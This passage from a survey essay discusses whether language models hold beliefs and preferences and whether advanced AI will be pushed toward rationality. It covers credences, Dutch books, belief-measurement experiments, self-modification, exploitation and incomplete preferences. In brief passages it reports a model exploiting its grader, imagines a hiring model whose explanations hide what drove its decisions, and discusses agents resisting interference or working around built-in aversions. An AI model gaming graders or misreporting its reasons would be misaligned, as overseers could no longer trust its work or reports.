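7. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, and Joyce's accuracy theorem makes a similar case against incoherent credences. A model that aims at truth should therefore be coherent.

Hofweber and colleagues assume that the network's internal states represent the world, which some sceptics deny. They describe three ways to make truth part of the standard. Developers can reward answers that human raters judge truthful, connect the model to the world through a camera, or select the training text for its truth, since text that merely happens to be true is not enough.

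To apply the last step to credences, they need a way to get them from a network that only gives probabilities to tokens. They ask the model whether a statement p is true and compare the probabilities of the possible answers:

credence in p = probability of assenting / (probability of assenting + probability of dissenting)

Suppose someone asks the adviser whether it will rain. It assigns a probability of 24% to "yes", "yeah" and similar answers, 56% to "no" and its variants, and 20% to evasions. Its credence in rain is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.30. The definition doesn't require the credences in rain and in no rain to add up to 1, so a model can still fail the coherence test. The definition also captures only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, and would give wrong results for a model that lies.

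Step 3 is the most doubtful. Suppose two developers train identical networks on the same text, but only one developer chose the text because it was true. The finished networks contain the same numbers and behave identically, yet by this argument only one of them may have beliefs. This would be strange if beliefs are supposed to explain behaviour.

Human evolution raises a similar problem. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people track the truth in many areas as a by-product. A language model can likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this, because they claim only that falsehood is not in itself a defect in a pretrained network's states. But if a system's origin sets the standard for its states, a false belief that helps a person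 have more children would not be defective either. They would need to explain why evolution made truth a standard for people when pretraining can't do so for networks.

Step 6 is uncertain too, because human raters can only reward what they think is true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. But if the argument works, the norms of coherence apply to many models in use today, since post-training commonly rewards correct answers.

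It may be unclear whether a model contradicts itself because it failed to be coherent or because it faithfully learnt contradictory text. To tell these explanations apart, Hase and colleagues trained a new model on partly artificial text whose coherence they controlled. Hofweber and colleagues report that the model's internal probabilities appeared to track the amount of incoherence in the text, but that current methods of changing a model's beliefs fell far short of Bayesian updating.

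Hofweber and colleagues also argue that Bayes' rule doesn't yet apply to language models, because without perception the models have no clear notion of evidence. This seems too strict. The researchers accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a forecasting system that reads the news gets information in much the same way.

### Looking for beliefs in the network or in its behaviour

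Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the network. Researchers often find out what people believe by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive money and may not want it. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number in a network, and restart it from exactly the same state. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal mark that labels a statement as true or false, or as likely to some degree, and that the model uses in working out what to write. They propose four conditions, which a mark can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

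- Accuracy: the marks mostly match the facts.
- Coherence: the marks on related statements fit together, such as those on "it will rain" and "it will stay dry".
- Uniformity: the same kind of mark works across subjects, for example for geography as well as weather.
- Use: the marks affect what the model writes.

A common method is to train a separate program, called a probe, to recover the network's beliefs from some of its internal activity, without the text of the prompt. A probe can't show that the network uses this information, so testing the last condition requires an experiment like the one Tsvilodub and colleagues ran on the flight-booking model. That model's recommendations partly followed the inserted beliefs, so by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard it has something belief-like to a degree.

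*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* uses the term "representationalist" for the approach of looking for internal states that could constitute beliefs. Interpretationists look at behaviour instead. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) define interpretationism as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. If the adviser gives a high chance of rain, recommends the hall and suggests umbrellas, we can predict all this by supposing that it believes rain is likely and wants the guests to stay dry. For an interpretationist, a system has a belief as long as such predictions succeed across enough situations.

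A system must therefore be somewhat rational to have beliefs at all. If its behaviour were so incoherent that no beliefs and desires predicted it, an interpretationist would call the system arational, like a toaster. Training history doesn't matter on this view, so even a model with only pretraining could have beliefs.

The choice between these views bears on whether a language model can do more than pass on what people wrote. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the idea that these models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which transmit content without creating any. They argue that even new sentences can inherit their meaning from human text. The comparison has more trouble explaining how a model could invent a name for something new and refer to it, since no person gave the name that meaning. An interpretationist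 can answer that the model has intentions of its own. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues instead that the outputs have no literal meaning because language models lack the necessary intentions. The paper still accepts that readers can gain knowledge from the outputs, as they can from tracks in the snow.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. Neither settles whether a model is conscious. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) recommends more caution about attributing consciousness to language models than about attributing beliefs and desires.

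### Predicting a statement and predicting an event

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the way language models produce text guarantees incoherence. A model asked for the chance of rain calculates how likely each possible answer, such as "30%" or "40%", is to come next in the text, rather than directly calculating the chance of rain. The answers it gives this way need not obey the laws of probability.

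Suppose the adviser is considering three sets of figures for Saturday. Each set is coherent, because the chance of rain equals the chance that the first rain falls in the morning plus the chance that it falls later:

| Set of figures | Probability the model gives this set | First rain in the morning | First rain later | Rain on Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
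| 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

We now ask for each chance in a separate conversation, and the software always picks the most likely answer. For the morning, the model answers 30%, because that answer has a probability of 40% and each alternative has a probability of 30%. For later in the day, it answers 40% for the same reason. For rain on Saturday, it should answer 70%, but it answers 30% because sets 2 and 3 agree on that figure and have a combined probability of 60%.

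These answers expose the model to a Dutch book. It will pay 0.30 for a ticket on rain in the morning and 0.40 for one on rain later, and sell a ticket on rain at any time for 0.30. The tickets cancel out, and the model loses 0.40 whether or not it rains. Goldstein gives a similar example for preferences, in which a model that spreads its probability over several rankings ends up with cyclic preferences, as in Condorcet's voting problem.

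A person who was uncertain between the three sets would average them. The chance of rain in the morning would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%. The other two averages are 25% and 46%, so the three figures are coherent.

The examples are valid, but they don't show that every language model must be incoherent. Goldstein's proof requires the most likely set of figures to have a probability below 50%. If set 1 had a probability of 60%, a model that always picked the most likely answer would give 30%, 40% and 70%, which is coherent. The proof also requires the probabilities of the answers to fit together according to their meaning, as they do in the table. Goldstein argues that training pushes models towards both conditions, because their training text contains many different claims about likelihood and training penalises extreme predictions.

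That is plausible for pretraining. Goldstein mentions post-training only in a footnote and calls it irrelevant, but it changes which answers the network is rewarded for making probable. If developers use the Brier score to reward stated probabilities, a model with the uncertainty in the table gets the most reward on average by always answering 21%, 25% and 46%. It still calculates a probability for each token, but those probabilities no longer predict what a typical writer would say. Damani and colleagues' model improved greatly under such a reward, though less on unfamiliar tasks. Post-training can therefore remove the cause of the incoherence, but it is not guaranteed to.

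Written reasoning also helps, because a model can list the three sets, calculate the average and then write "21%", which is by then almost the only sensible continuation. Random sampling still affects the reasoning, so the model may consider different possibilities in another conversation and reach a different average. Exact coherence across separate conversations remains unlikely, but the gaps can be small, as Potash found for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

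The user can also average many answers. If the adviser in the table samples its answers according to their probabilities, its averages over many runs will be 21%, 25% and 46%. The adviser's underlying uncertainty is coherent, and the incoherence comes from taking one answer at a time.

Goldstein also objects to calling any internal state of a language model a belief. In people, beliefs combine with desires to determine how attractive each action is. A language model picks its output by probability, and probabilities don't combine the way expected values do. For example, the probability of "rain in the morning or later" is the sum of two probabilities, while the expected value of an option with two possible outcomes is a weighted average.

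But a model can choose well even if its token probabilities are not expected values, as long as it gives the best action the highest probability. If the garden is worth 70 on average and the hall 60, an adviser that gives "garden" a probability of 99% almost always chooses correctly. The model could have compared the two values in an earlier layer or in its written reasoning. Goldstein accepts that this is possible in principle, but argues that the outputs would still lack the coherence of rational action. Measurement is a better way than studying the network's design to settle how much coherence a system needs and how much today's models have.

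### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured whether one number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different prompts. They tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas:

- Medicine: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given details such as age, weight and blood pressure history.
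- A social game: whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf.
- Science: which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case, writing out its reasoning before each answer. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a range and in words such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. One of these was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 presented four decision thresholds in three ways each. For the 20% threshold, the model was told to act if the probability was at least 20%, told to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gains 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. An agent that maximises expected value would act above 20% in all three versions.

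A single number could predict any behaviour if the rule connecting them were complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder therefore allowed only simple rules, under which a higher belief always makes the model more likely to act. For decisions, the rule is

log-odds of acting = b × (log-odds of belief − log-odds of tipping point)

The model acts half the time at the tipping point, and b measures how sharply its behaviour changes there. Suppose the tipping point is 20% and the model's belief that a patient has kidney disease is 30%. The model then recommends screening 63% of the time if b is 1 and more than 99% of the time if b is 10.

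Smolin and Wilder estimated these rules from one group of cases. For each new case, they inferred the model's belief from its three statements of likelihood and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring the belief from the decisions and predicting the statements. They scored the predictions mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

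For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained about 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. The strongest models remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder tested the rules on a type of decision or an area that they hadn't used to estimate those rules. Adding a second number or allowing more flexible rules didn't noticeably improve the predictions. The single probability that the best models stated was over 90% as useful as a belief inferred from all the other answers.

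Weaker models often had to be more confident to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. The strongest model showed little sign of such framing effects. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a weaker model can still have a degree of belief but translate it inconsistently into numbers and choices.

For an interpretationist, this is good evidence that the strongest models have beliefs about these questions. It also weakens Goldstein's case, because the models answered in separate conversations with random sampling, where he expects the most trouble. Their answers varied, but beliefs were still useful for predicting them. But the experiment didn't test whether probabilities for related events are consistent, so a model could do well on it and still be open to a Dutch book.

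A sceptic can accept all the results and still deny that the models believe anything. If a simple formula calculated each patient's risk and recommended screening above a threshold, its recommendations would be perfectly predictable from one number. An interpretationist can reply that a language model also handles games, experiments and decisions in many different wordings, so attributing beliefs to it explains far more than attributing them to the formula does. How wide a range of tasks a system must handle to count as having beliefs is a matter of judgement. For a representationalist, the experiment doesn't show whether the answers come from an internal state that meets conditions like Herrmann and Levinstein's. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, it also remains open whether that state has truth as its standard.

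The experiment also provides little evidence about the models' own desires, because nearly all the decision prompts specified a threshold or payoffs. Zhou and Ackerman found at most a small effect of preferences in their writing competition. The evidence that language models act on beliefs is therefore stronger than the evidence that they act on desires of their own. The inferred beliefs don't have to be correct, because a model that was always sure older patients had healthy kidneys could be just as predictable.

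### Network, conversation or character

A language model may sound calm and careful in one conversation and furious in the next. According to Goldstein's summary, Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) compare the model to a role-playing device that takes on different characters in different contexts. On this view, the wedding adviser is a character, and the network would not necessarily share the character's beliefs, just as an actor who plays a confident forecaster need not believe the forecast.

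Goldstein makes a related distinction between the agent of the model and the agent of the context. Within one conversation, the adviser can use its earlier answers of 30% for rain in the morning and 40% for rain later to give 70% for rain on Saturday. Each conversation could then have its own coherent agent, whose views depend partly on what it happened to say first. In a new conversation, the couple may get an agent that starts from 10% and 20%. Goldstein compares this to people with cyclic preferences who stick to their earlier choices. It is unclear whether such people have coherent preferences or only avoid acting on the conflicting ones.

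Smolin and Wilder measured how much beliefs differ between conversations with the same network. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each area, then sampled five probabilities after each passage. About half the variation in a model's answers about a given case came from differences between the passages. Answers that followed one passage helped to predict answers that followed another, but usually less well than answers that followed the same passage. Conversations with the same network therefore seem to start from broadly similar beliefs, which the reasoning then changes.

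Role play alone can't explain away a language model's good reasoning. An actor can play an angry man without being angry, but can't improvise the part of a mathematician who solves new equations correctly unless someone solves them. Similarly, saying that a model is playing a competent adviser doesn't explain how the network works out what such an adviser would say.

### Whether copied reasoning is brittle

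*We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a 2023 essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that a language model is rational only because it emulates rational people. In pretraining, a network that reads a chess game gets the same reward for predicting the loser's moves as the winner's. The model answers questions because answers usually follow questions, and makes plans because plans usually follow goals. Nothing in this process directly promotes accurate beliefs or success. The essay accepts that the resulting rationality is real but considers it brittle, because the model may switch from emulating a rational person to emulating someone else, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot became "angry" with a user. A future system in that state might pursue a destructive goal very competently.

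A commenter replied that people often publish a result without showing their work. Suppose a network has to predict what follows "187 × 46 =". If it has never seen this calculation, it can't copy the answer. To reliably give 8,602 a high probability, it needs a procedure for multiplying the numbers, not just knowledge of what people's calculations look like. Although the network learnt this procedure by predicting human text, the procedure may not resemble human arithmetic and so may not be an imitation of human reasoning.

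The reply is convincing about where the reasoning comes from, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is reliable. The essay's author answered that models may have fewer irrational failures as they improve, but aren't guaranteed to stop having them. A network could have a good procedure for multiplication and still fail to use it when the conversation turns hostile.

The essay is less convincing about models with extensive post-training. It acknowledges that later stages of training may change its conclusions, but treats them as a thin layer over pretraining. Developers now reward models directly for correct answers and working programs, so some of their rationality is no longer incidental. Models trained this way can still be brittle, because they can learn habits that earn rewards in training but fail elsewhere, or learn to exploit the grader, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

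Whether a model's reasoning is brittle depends on the model and the task. Researchers can measure brittleness by changing a problem's setting while keeping the problem the same, and seeing whether performance declines gradually or collapses. The detours that Arghal and colleagues' model made for useless keys are a sign of brittleness. Smolin and Wilder's results are more encouraging, since the strongest models acted on much the same belief across several wordings and three very different subjects. Smolin and Wilder didn't test whether the models would do so with an abusive user or after a very long conversation.

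### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can have beliefs and reason reliably, yet give reasons that played no part in its decision. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that interviews job applicants, recommends whom to hire and explains its choices. Its explanations may mention only experience and skill even though the applicants' race or gender influenced its recommendations, and an employer who read the explanations would find nothing wrong.

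A model can score highly and still have the same problem, as in the vacuous coherence that Mohammad and Hasan described. Smolin and Wilder's method doesn't fully rule out such cases either, because it shows that one number predicts a model's answers, but not how the model arrived at that number. In the kidney cases, a model might rely only on a patient's age while its written reasoning discussed diabetes and blood pressure.

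To find out which reasons mattered, researchers have to alter the network's internal activity, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did, or alter the input, and then measure the effect. For example, an employer could submit the same application many times under a man's name and a woman's name, and compare how often the model recommends an interview. If the rates differ consistently while the model's explanations stay the same, the explanations omit a factor that affected the decision.

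## Arguments that advanced AI will be pushed toward rationality

Current language models only partly meet the standards of rationality, but later systems may come closer. Krueger (2019), in *Let’s talk about “Convergent Rationality”*, gave the name "convergent rationality" to the thesis that sufficiently capable systems tend to become more rational, whatever their starting design. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways this could happen: an agent might repair its own incoherence, its makers might design or select against it, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones.

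### Agents that repair themselves

The classic argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argues that self-improving systems will try to act like rational economic agents. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system with a goal takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. If the system can change its own software, an improvement today will help it in everything it does later, so it will look for improvements.
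3. Every irrationality can cost the system something it values and bring nothing in return.
4. The system will therefore remove its irrationalities, and in the limit it will maximise expected utility.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argues that self-modification pushes systems toward rationality more strongly than competition does. Competition removes only the weaknesses that rivals and predators already exploit, while a system that studies its own design can look for every possible weakness. He expects it to remove them all "if it is not too expensive".

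The argument assumes that the system has a goal and will use any available means to achieve it, which isn't true of every AI system. Krueger considers a program trained to classify images as accurately as possible. If high accuracy were its overriding goal, it would try to tamper with its test, for example by replacing all the images with pictures of cats. In his experience, ordinary training methods don't produce programs that do this, even when they have the chance. Because such a program doesn't pursue the score it was trained on, it has no reason to repair itself.

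Even an agent with preferences may leave its incoherence alone. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself without outside help:

- It can detect the incoherence, which may be hard if the conflict involves many preferences at once.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
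- The prospect of loss leads it to change its preferences. It might instead conclude that losing the money is fine, because each trade along the way was an improvement.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

Suppose the wedding adviser meets all four conditions but prefers the garden to the marquee, the marquee to the hall and the hall to the garden. To get rid of this cycle, it has to drop or reverse one of these preferences. If the new version prefers the garden to the hall, it will pay to swap the hall for the garden, which the present version regards as paying to make things worse. Bales (2023) uses a case of this kind in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* to show that becoming coherent has a downside by the agent's own standards. The change may still be worthwhile if the adviser would otherwise go round the cycle many times, but not if it expects to make only one choice.

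Turning a loose set of preferences into an exact utility function is also risky, because an agent that maximises the function will sacrifice anything the function leaves out for the smallest gain in what it includes. *AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of Omohundro's paper, points out that an agent with a limited understanding of itself could reasonably fear losing values that it failed to write down. It might then prefer to stay slightly incoherent.

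The same analysis separates a weak claim, that an AI system could develop in the way Omohundro describes, from the strong claim that it very likely would, and finds good support only for the weak one. Its main counterexample to the strong claim is people, many of whom make little effort to become more rational, while some avoid it. The Puritan minister John Cotton warned that learning and wit make a person fitter to serve Satan. Another example is people who give up some mental ability for pleasure. One reader objected that a rational agent would do the same, since it would be trading a means for an end. People also can't rewrite their own brains, so their behavior is only weak evidence about machines that can rewrite their code.

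### Rational agents as fixed points

*Why will an AGI be rational?*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives a more abstract version of the argument:

1. An agent that keeps modifying itself produces a series of versions.
2. The series eventually settles on a version that makes no further changes, called a fixed point.
3. Irrational agents usually see their irrationalities as flaws and change them, so few of them are fixed points.
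4. Most series will therefore end with a rational agent.

The essay's example is an agent that discounts future rewards too steeply at first. Suppose it divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days it has to wait. Today, on day 0, it prefers a reward of 100 on day 13 to a reward of 50 on day 10, because 100/14 is about 7.1 and 50/11 is about 4.5. When day 10 arrives, it will prefer the 50, because 50/1 is 50 and 100/4 is 25. If it can rewrite itself today, it has a good reason to prevent this change of mind.

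Self-modification makes such an agent more consistent without making its aims more sensible. The agent can prevent the reversal by fixing the weights it currently gives to each date. It will then be consistent over time but still care eleven times as much about a reward today as about the same reward on day 10, so it need not become more and more long-term minded, as the essay expects it to. One of Krueger's readers gives a more extreme case, in which an agent that cares only about the next hour builds a successor that forever cares only about that same hour. The successor might spend centuries worrying that its clock was wrong.

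Some irrational agents are fixed points too. The essay mentions an agent with a strong aversion to changing its own irrationalities, but describes such cases as artificial and rare. Omohundro thinks that a system would treat such an aversion as another obstacle and work around it, perhaps by building a separate agent to do the forbidden work. It would do so only if its other aims outweighed the aversion. How rare these agents are among all possible agents also matters less than which agents developers build, and a developer could deliberately choose a starting design with such an aversion.

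### How rational an agent must be to start with

Krueger suspects that self-improvement has limits that depend on the starting point. He compares it to counting, where adding 1 to a finite number never gets you to infinity, and you can get past infinity only by starting there. Similarly, an imperfect agent might fix many of its faults but never adopt a kind of reasoning that it can't recognise as better. This is only an analogy, and there is no scale of rationality on which to locate such a limit.

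A reader of Krueger's essay replied with an example in favour of convergence. An agent reasons perfectly, except that its designer made it certain that 51 is prime. No evidence can change this belief, because Bayes' rule never moves a credence of 1. When the agent designs a successor, it sees no need to build in the belief, because it expects any good reasoner to discover that 51 is prime. The successor instead finds that 51 = 3 × 17, and so avoids an error that the first agent could never have noticed.

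This is a clever answer to the claim that an agent can fix only the faults it can see, but it works only if the agent designs its successor from scratch and never checks it on this point. An agent that copied its own code and made a few improvements would pass the error on. An agent that started from scratch but asked its successor whether 51 was prime would treat the correct answer as a defect and keep repairing the successor until it answered wrongly. This is a serious weakness, because careful builders test their products.

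The reader also admitted that the agent in the example is almost perfectly rational, with one fault added. A language model's faults are unlikely to be so isolated. If a model misjudges evidence in general, it will also misjudge the evidence about which changes would improve it.

Where Omohundro's conditions hold, self-modification mainly supports preference coherence and goal achievement, because the agent judges each change by its own goals. It supports accurate and calibrated beliefs only where errors interfere with those goals. An adviser that cares about weddings has reason to correct its rain forecasts but little reason to correct its beliefs about Jupiter's moons.

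### Losing to others

An agent that doesn't repair itself might lose out to agents that exploit its mistakes. Bales sets out the simplest version of this argument and rejects all its premises:

1. A trader can lead any agent that violates an axiom of expected utility theory into a guaranteed loss.
2. AI systems at least as capable as people will not be open to such losses.
3. These systems will therefore satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximised expected utility.
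4. Knowing this helps us to predict what they will do.

Violating continuity doesn't expose an agent to guaranteed losses. Suppose a couple would rather marry in a dry garden than in a hall, and in a hall than in a wet garden, but would choose the hall if there were any chance of rain, however small. They would pay as much to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of rain as to remove a 1% chance. Each payment makes a wet wedding less likely, so the loss isn't guaranteed, even though paying so much to remove a tiny risk looks foolish. Bales thinks a capable AI system might behave like this if, for example, it regarded some outcome as infinitely bad.

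The claim that capable systems will avoid exploitation is more plausible. Developers will work extremely hard to make these systems competent, and competent agents don't usually give money away. But Bales argues that complete immunity to exploitation would bring few benefits and considerable drawbacks.

The benefits are small because a weakness does harm only if somebody exploits it. A trader would have to know the adviser's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the venues. Such a trader could often profit more easily, for example by lying about the forecast or threatening to cancel the booking, and these tactics work just as well on an agent that satisfies every axiom. Arkes and colleagues found no study in which a real person repeatedly lost money because of cyclic preferences. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce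 cyclic preferences.

Bales points out that making every preference consistent would take computation, as well as effort that developers could use for other improvements. A developer would do better to fix only the inconsistencies that are likely to matter.

Dutch books extend the argument to beliefs, but they are a poor guide to what competition would reward. Suppose one adviser gives a 30% chance of rain and a 71% chance of a dry day, and buys bets at those odds. A bookmaker who sells it a ticket on each outcome, with the winning ticket paying 1, makes a sure profit of 0.01. Another adviser gives 50% to each outcome when the true chance of rain is 30%. Its credences are coherent, but a bookmaker who knows the true chance can sell it rain tickets worth 0.30 for 0.50 and make an average of 0.20 on each. Competition with well-informed rivals would therefore do more to improve the second adviser's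 accuracy than the first adviser's coherence.

### Whether coherence leads to pursuing goals

Many people who use the exploitation argument want to show that advanced AI will pursue goals persistently, gather resources and resist interference. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that coherence doesn't imply this. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument in two premises and a conclusion:

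1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So the fact that a system's behaviour maximises some utility function doesn't imply that it is goal-directed.

Even a robot that lies twitching on the floor maximises a utility function that values exactly those twitches. The commenter accepts the argument as sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

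Grace replies that Shah's argument is about what coherence strictly implies, while forecasts are about what is likely. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it could make goal-directed behaviour much more likely.

Her other reply is that being able to describe an agent's behaviour as coherent doesn't show that the agent is coherent. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, but the second couple have a reason to settle their dispute and drive off. Similarly, if the twitching robot has conflicting preferences and can notice and correct them, its behaviour will change.

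Grace also gives the example of an assistant that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for extra morning classes, then saves $1 by giving up everything except evening sessions. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. If the assistant just wants to get a good membership and save money, it has a reason to weigh the two goals consistently, though an observer could invent a strange preference that explains its choices.

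She expects such reforms to make agents more goal-directed on average. If an agent will trade up to 15 blue balls for a red one and will also trade a red ball for 10 blue ones, it can lose 5 blue balls each time it gets a red ball and trades it back. The obvious fix is for the agent to settle on one rate, perhaps 12 blue balls for a red one. The agent is much less likely to come to value some elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake.

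That is a reasonable guess about agents that already want ordinary things. Grace acknowledges that it doesn't apply to systems that have no preferences to begin with, and she doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years under this pressure. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since computers have quickly done other things that took evolution a very long time, but it is a reason not to assume that the pressure always makes agents coherent.

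Bales accepts Shah's point that expected utility alone predicts nothing. A useful prediction also needs limits on what the system might want, which must come from evidence about real systems or from a further argument, such as the claim that simple goals are easier to compute with. He suggests that once we know what a system wants, the exact mathematics of utility may add little. He ends with a modest version of the exploitation argument, in which the danger of exploitation pushes AI systems somewhat closer to maximising expected utility, mostly in situations they often meet or in which somebody is likely to take advantage of them. This argument supports preference coherence only locally, and it supports goal achievement only indirectly, in the way Grace describes.

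### The dispute over completeness

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to a different part of the argument. He argues that an agent can leave some options unranked, violating completeness, without ever having to accept a guaranteed loss. He hopes to use such gaps in an agent's preferences to design AI systems that willingly shut down when someone presses a button.

Someone who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Suppose a couple choosing a venue prefer neither the garden nor the family farm. If they are indifferent, an offer of free flowers at the garden would make them prefer it. If they have a preferential gap, they may still prefer neither, because the venues are so different that flowers hardly matter.

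No utility function can represent these preferences. The farm would need the same utility as the garden with flowers and the garden without, but the couple prefer the garden with flowers, so its utility must be higher. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, makes this point with pizza toppings.

The gap seems to open the way to a money pump:

1. The couple have booked the garden with flowers. A trader offers them the farm instead, and they accept, since they don't prefer what they have.
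2. The trader then offers them the garden without flowers in exchange for the farm, and they accept for the same reason.

They have lost the flowers and gained nothing in return. But their preferences didn't require them to accept either swap. Thornley suggests a rule that they never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, they would refuse the garden without flowers because they had already given up the garden with flowers. They would keep the farm, which they don't consider worse than what they started with.

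Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an agent with no preference between two goods won't object to swapping them, so a trader can always get it to make whichever swap completes a cycle. This is true of an indifferent agent, but an agent with a preferential gap can object, and Thornley's rule gives it a reason to do so.

Yudkowsky also relied on the complete class theorem. According to the theorem, a policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities if no alternative policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Thornley answered that the theorem assumes complete preferences, so it can't be used to prove that agents must have them. Yudkowsky compared this to observing that the theorem doesn't apply to a rock. He wanted an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, has incomplete preferences, and never passes up free money. Another participant pointed out that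 an agent with incomplete preferences need not turn down every large gain. Someone who can't rank an apple against a banana can still happily swap the apple for a banana and $10,000.

A better objection to Thornley's rule is that it may require the agent to know which offers are coming. Suppose the adviser prefers the garden to the marquee and the marquee to the hall, but can't rank the garden against the hall. Offered the garden or the hall, it picks the hall, then pays 10 to move to the marquee. Someone then offers it the garden for another 10. The adviser prefers the garden to the marquee even at that price, but the rule forbids the swap because the adviser would end up paying 20 for a garden it had turned down for free. If it had foreseen all the offers, it would have taken the garden at the start. Thornley has conceded that AI systems may often lack this foresight, and that cases like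 this one may give some reason to expect transitive preferences.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them. One can picture such an agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can each veto a swap. Suppose the committee has a plain garden. One member ranks a garden with flowers first, the plain garden second and a farm last, while the other ranks the farm first, the garden with flowers second and the plain garden last. They could swap the plain garden for the farm and then the farm for the garden with flowers, which both prefer to the plain garden. But the first member vetoes the first swap and the second would veto the second, so they keep the plain garden. Both would gain by agreeing in advance to allow the two swaps. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences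 will tend to make such agreements, which will complete their preferences.

In a comment on the essay, Thornley agreed that a committee that vetoes one swap at a time does badly, but replied that this is only one way to choose with incomplete preferences. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) offers theorems to support his view that agents with these preferences can avoid strategies certain to do worse than an alternative.

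Thornley seems right that exploitation doesn't force agents to complete their preferences, but his rule makes an agent's choices depend on its history. A couple who began with the farm could accept the plain garden, while the couple who gave up the garden with flowers must refuse it. After the first trade, the second couple act as if they ranked the farm above the plain garden. An observer who saw only those later choices might struggle to tell the couple from an agent with complete preferences, though an agent with many gaps could behave differently over time. Keeping track of every rejected offer also takes memory, so a developer might find complete preferences simpler to build. Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how AI systems behave, but he doesn't defend this in detail.

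### What developers and customers reward

Developers can make a system more rational even if it has no wish to change and nobody exploits it. The argument from training and selection is simple:

1. Developers keep changing AI systems in ways that raise test scores, users' ratings and sales.
2. Graders, users and customers reward correct, consistent and effective work.
3. More rational systems do more of this work.
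4. So later systems will be more rational.

This argument fits the way companies build language models today, and it doesn't depend on whether a model has preferences. Developers would have a reason to change even a perfectly coherent system if its preferences differed from theirs. In one of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but your AI system, which may be coherent, buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays.

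In a comment on Krueger's essay, Shah argues that people's own goals are a better reason to expect goal-directed AI than any theorem about utility, because building systems that pursue those goals is the way people know to get what they want. They could also build systems that don't pursue goals of their own, such as Google Maps. Krueger agrees that developers' incentives matter more than any tendency of AI systems to become rational by themselves. He adds that rationality is partly a design choice, since a developer can build a system that plans only a short way ahead or uses a deliberately flawed model of the world.

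Training might also produce goal pursuit that nobody designed. If a task is complicated enough, the simplest solution training can find may be a process inside the network that represents a goal and searches for ways to reach it. Krueger thinks this is broadly correct. Such a process would make the system better at achieving a goal, though perhaps not the one the developer wanted.

This argument applies mainly to the kinds of rationality that customers pay for. A company that buys a programming assistant can check whether the program runs, but it will never find out whether the assistant has transitive preferences over kayaks and electricity generators, and has little reason to care. The pressure is therefore strongest towards achieving goals on tasks whose results someone can check. Developers also have reason to make an AI's beliefs and preferences more coherent where a contradiction would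 spoil the work or embarrass them.

Longer tasks may add to the pressure toward rationality. Jhaveri and colleagues argue that an agent working for hours will meet many failures, and after each one it must decide whether to persist, try something else, ask for help or give up. To choose well, it needs an accurate sense of its progress. When several agents work together, each must also be predictable enough for the others to plan around it. Current models don't manage this reliably, and the characters they adopt still drift over long conversations.

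### Training for consistency

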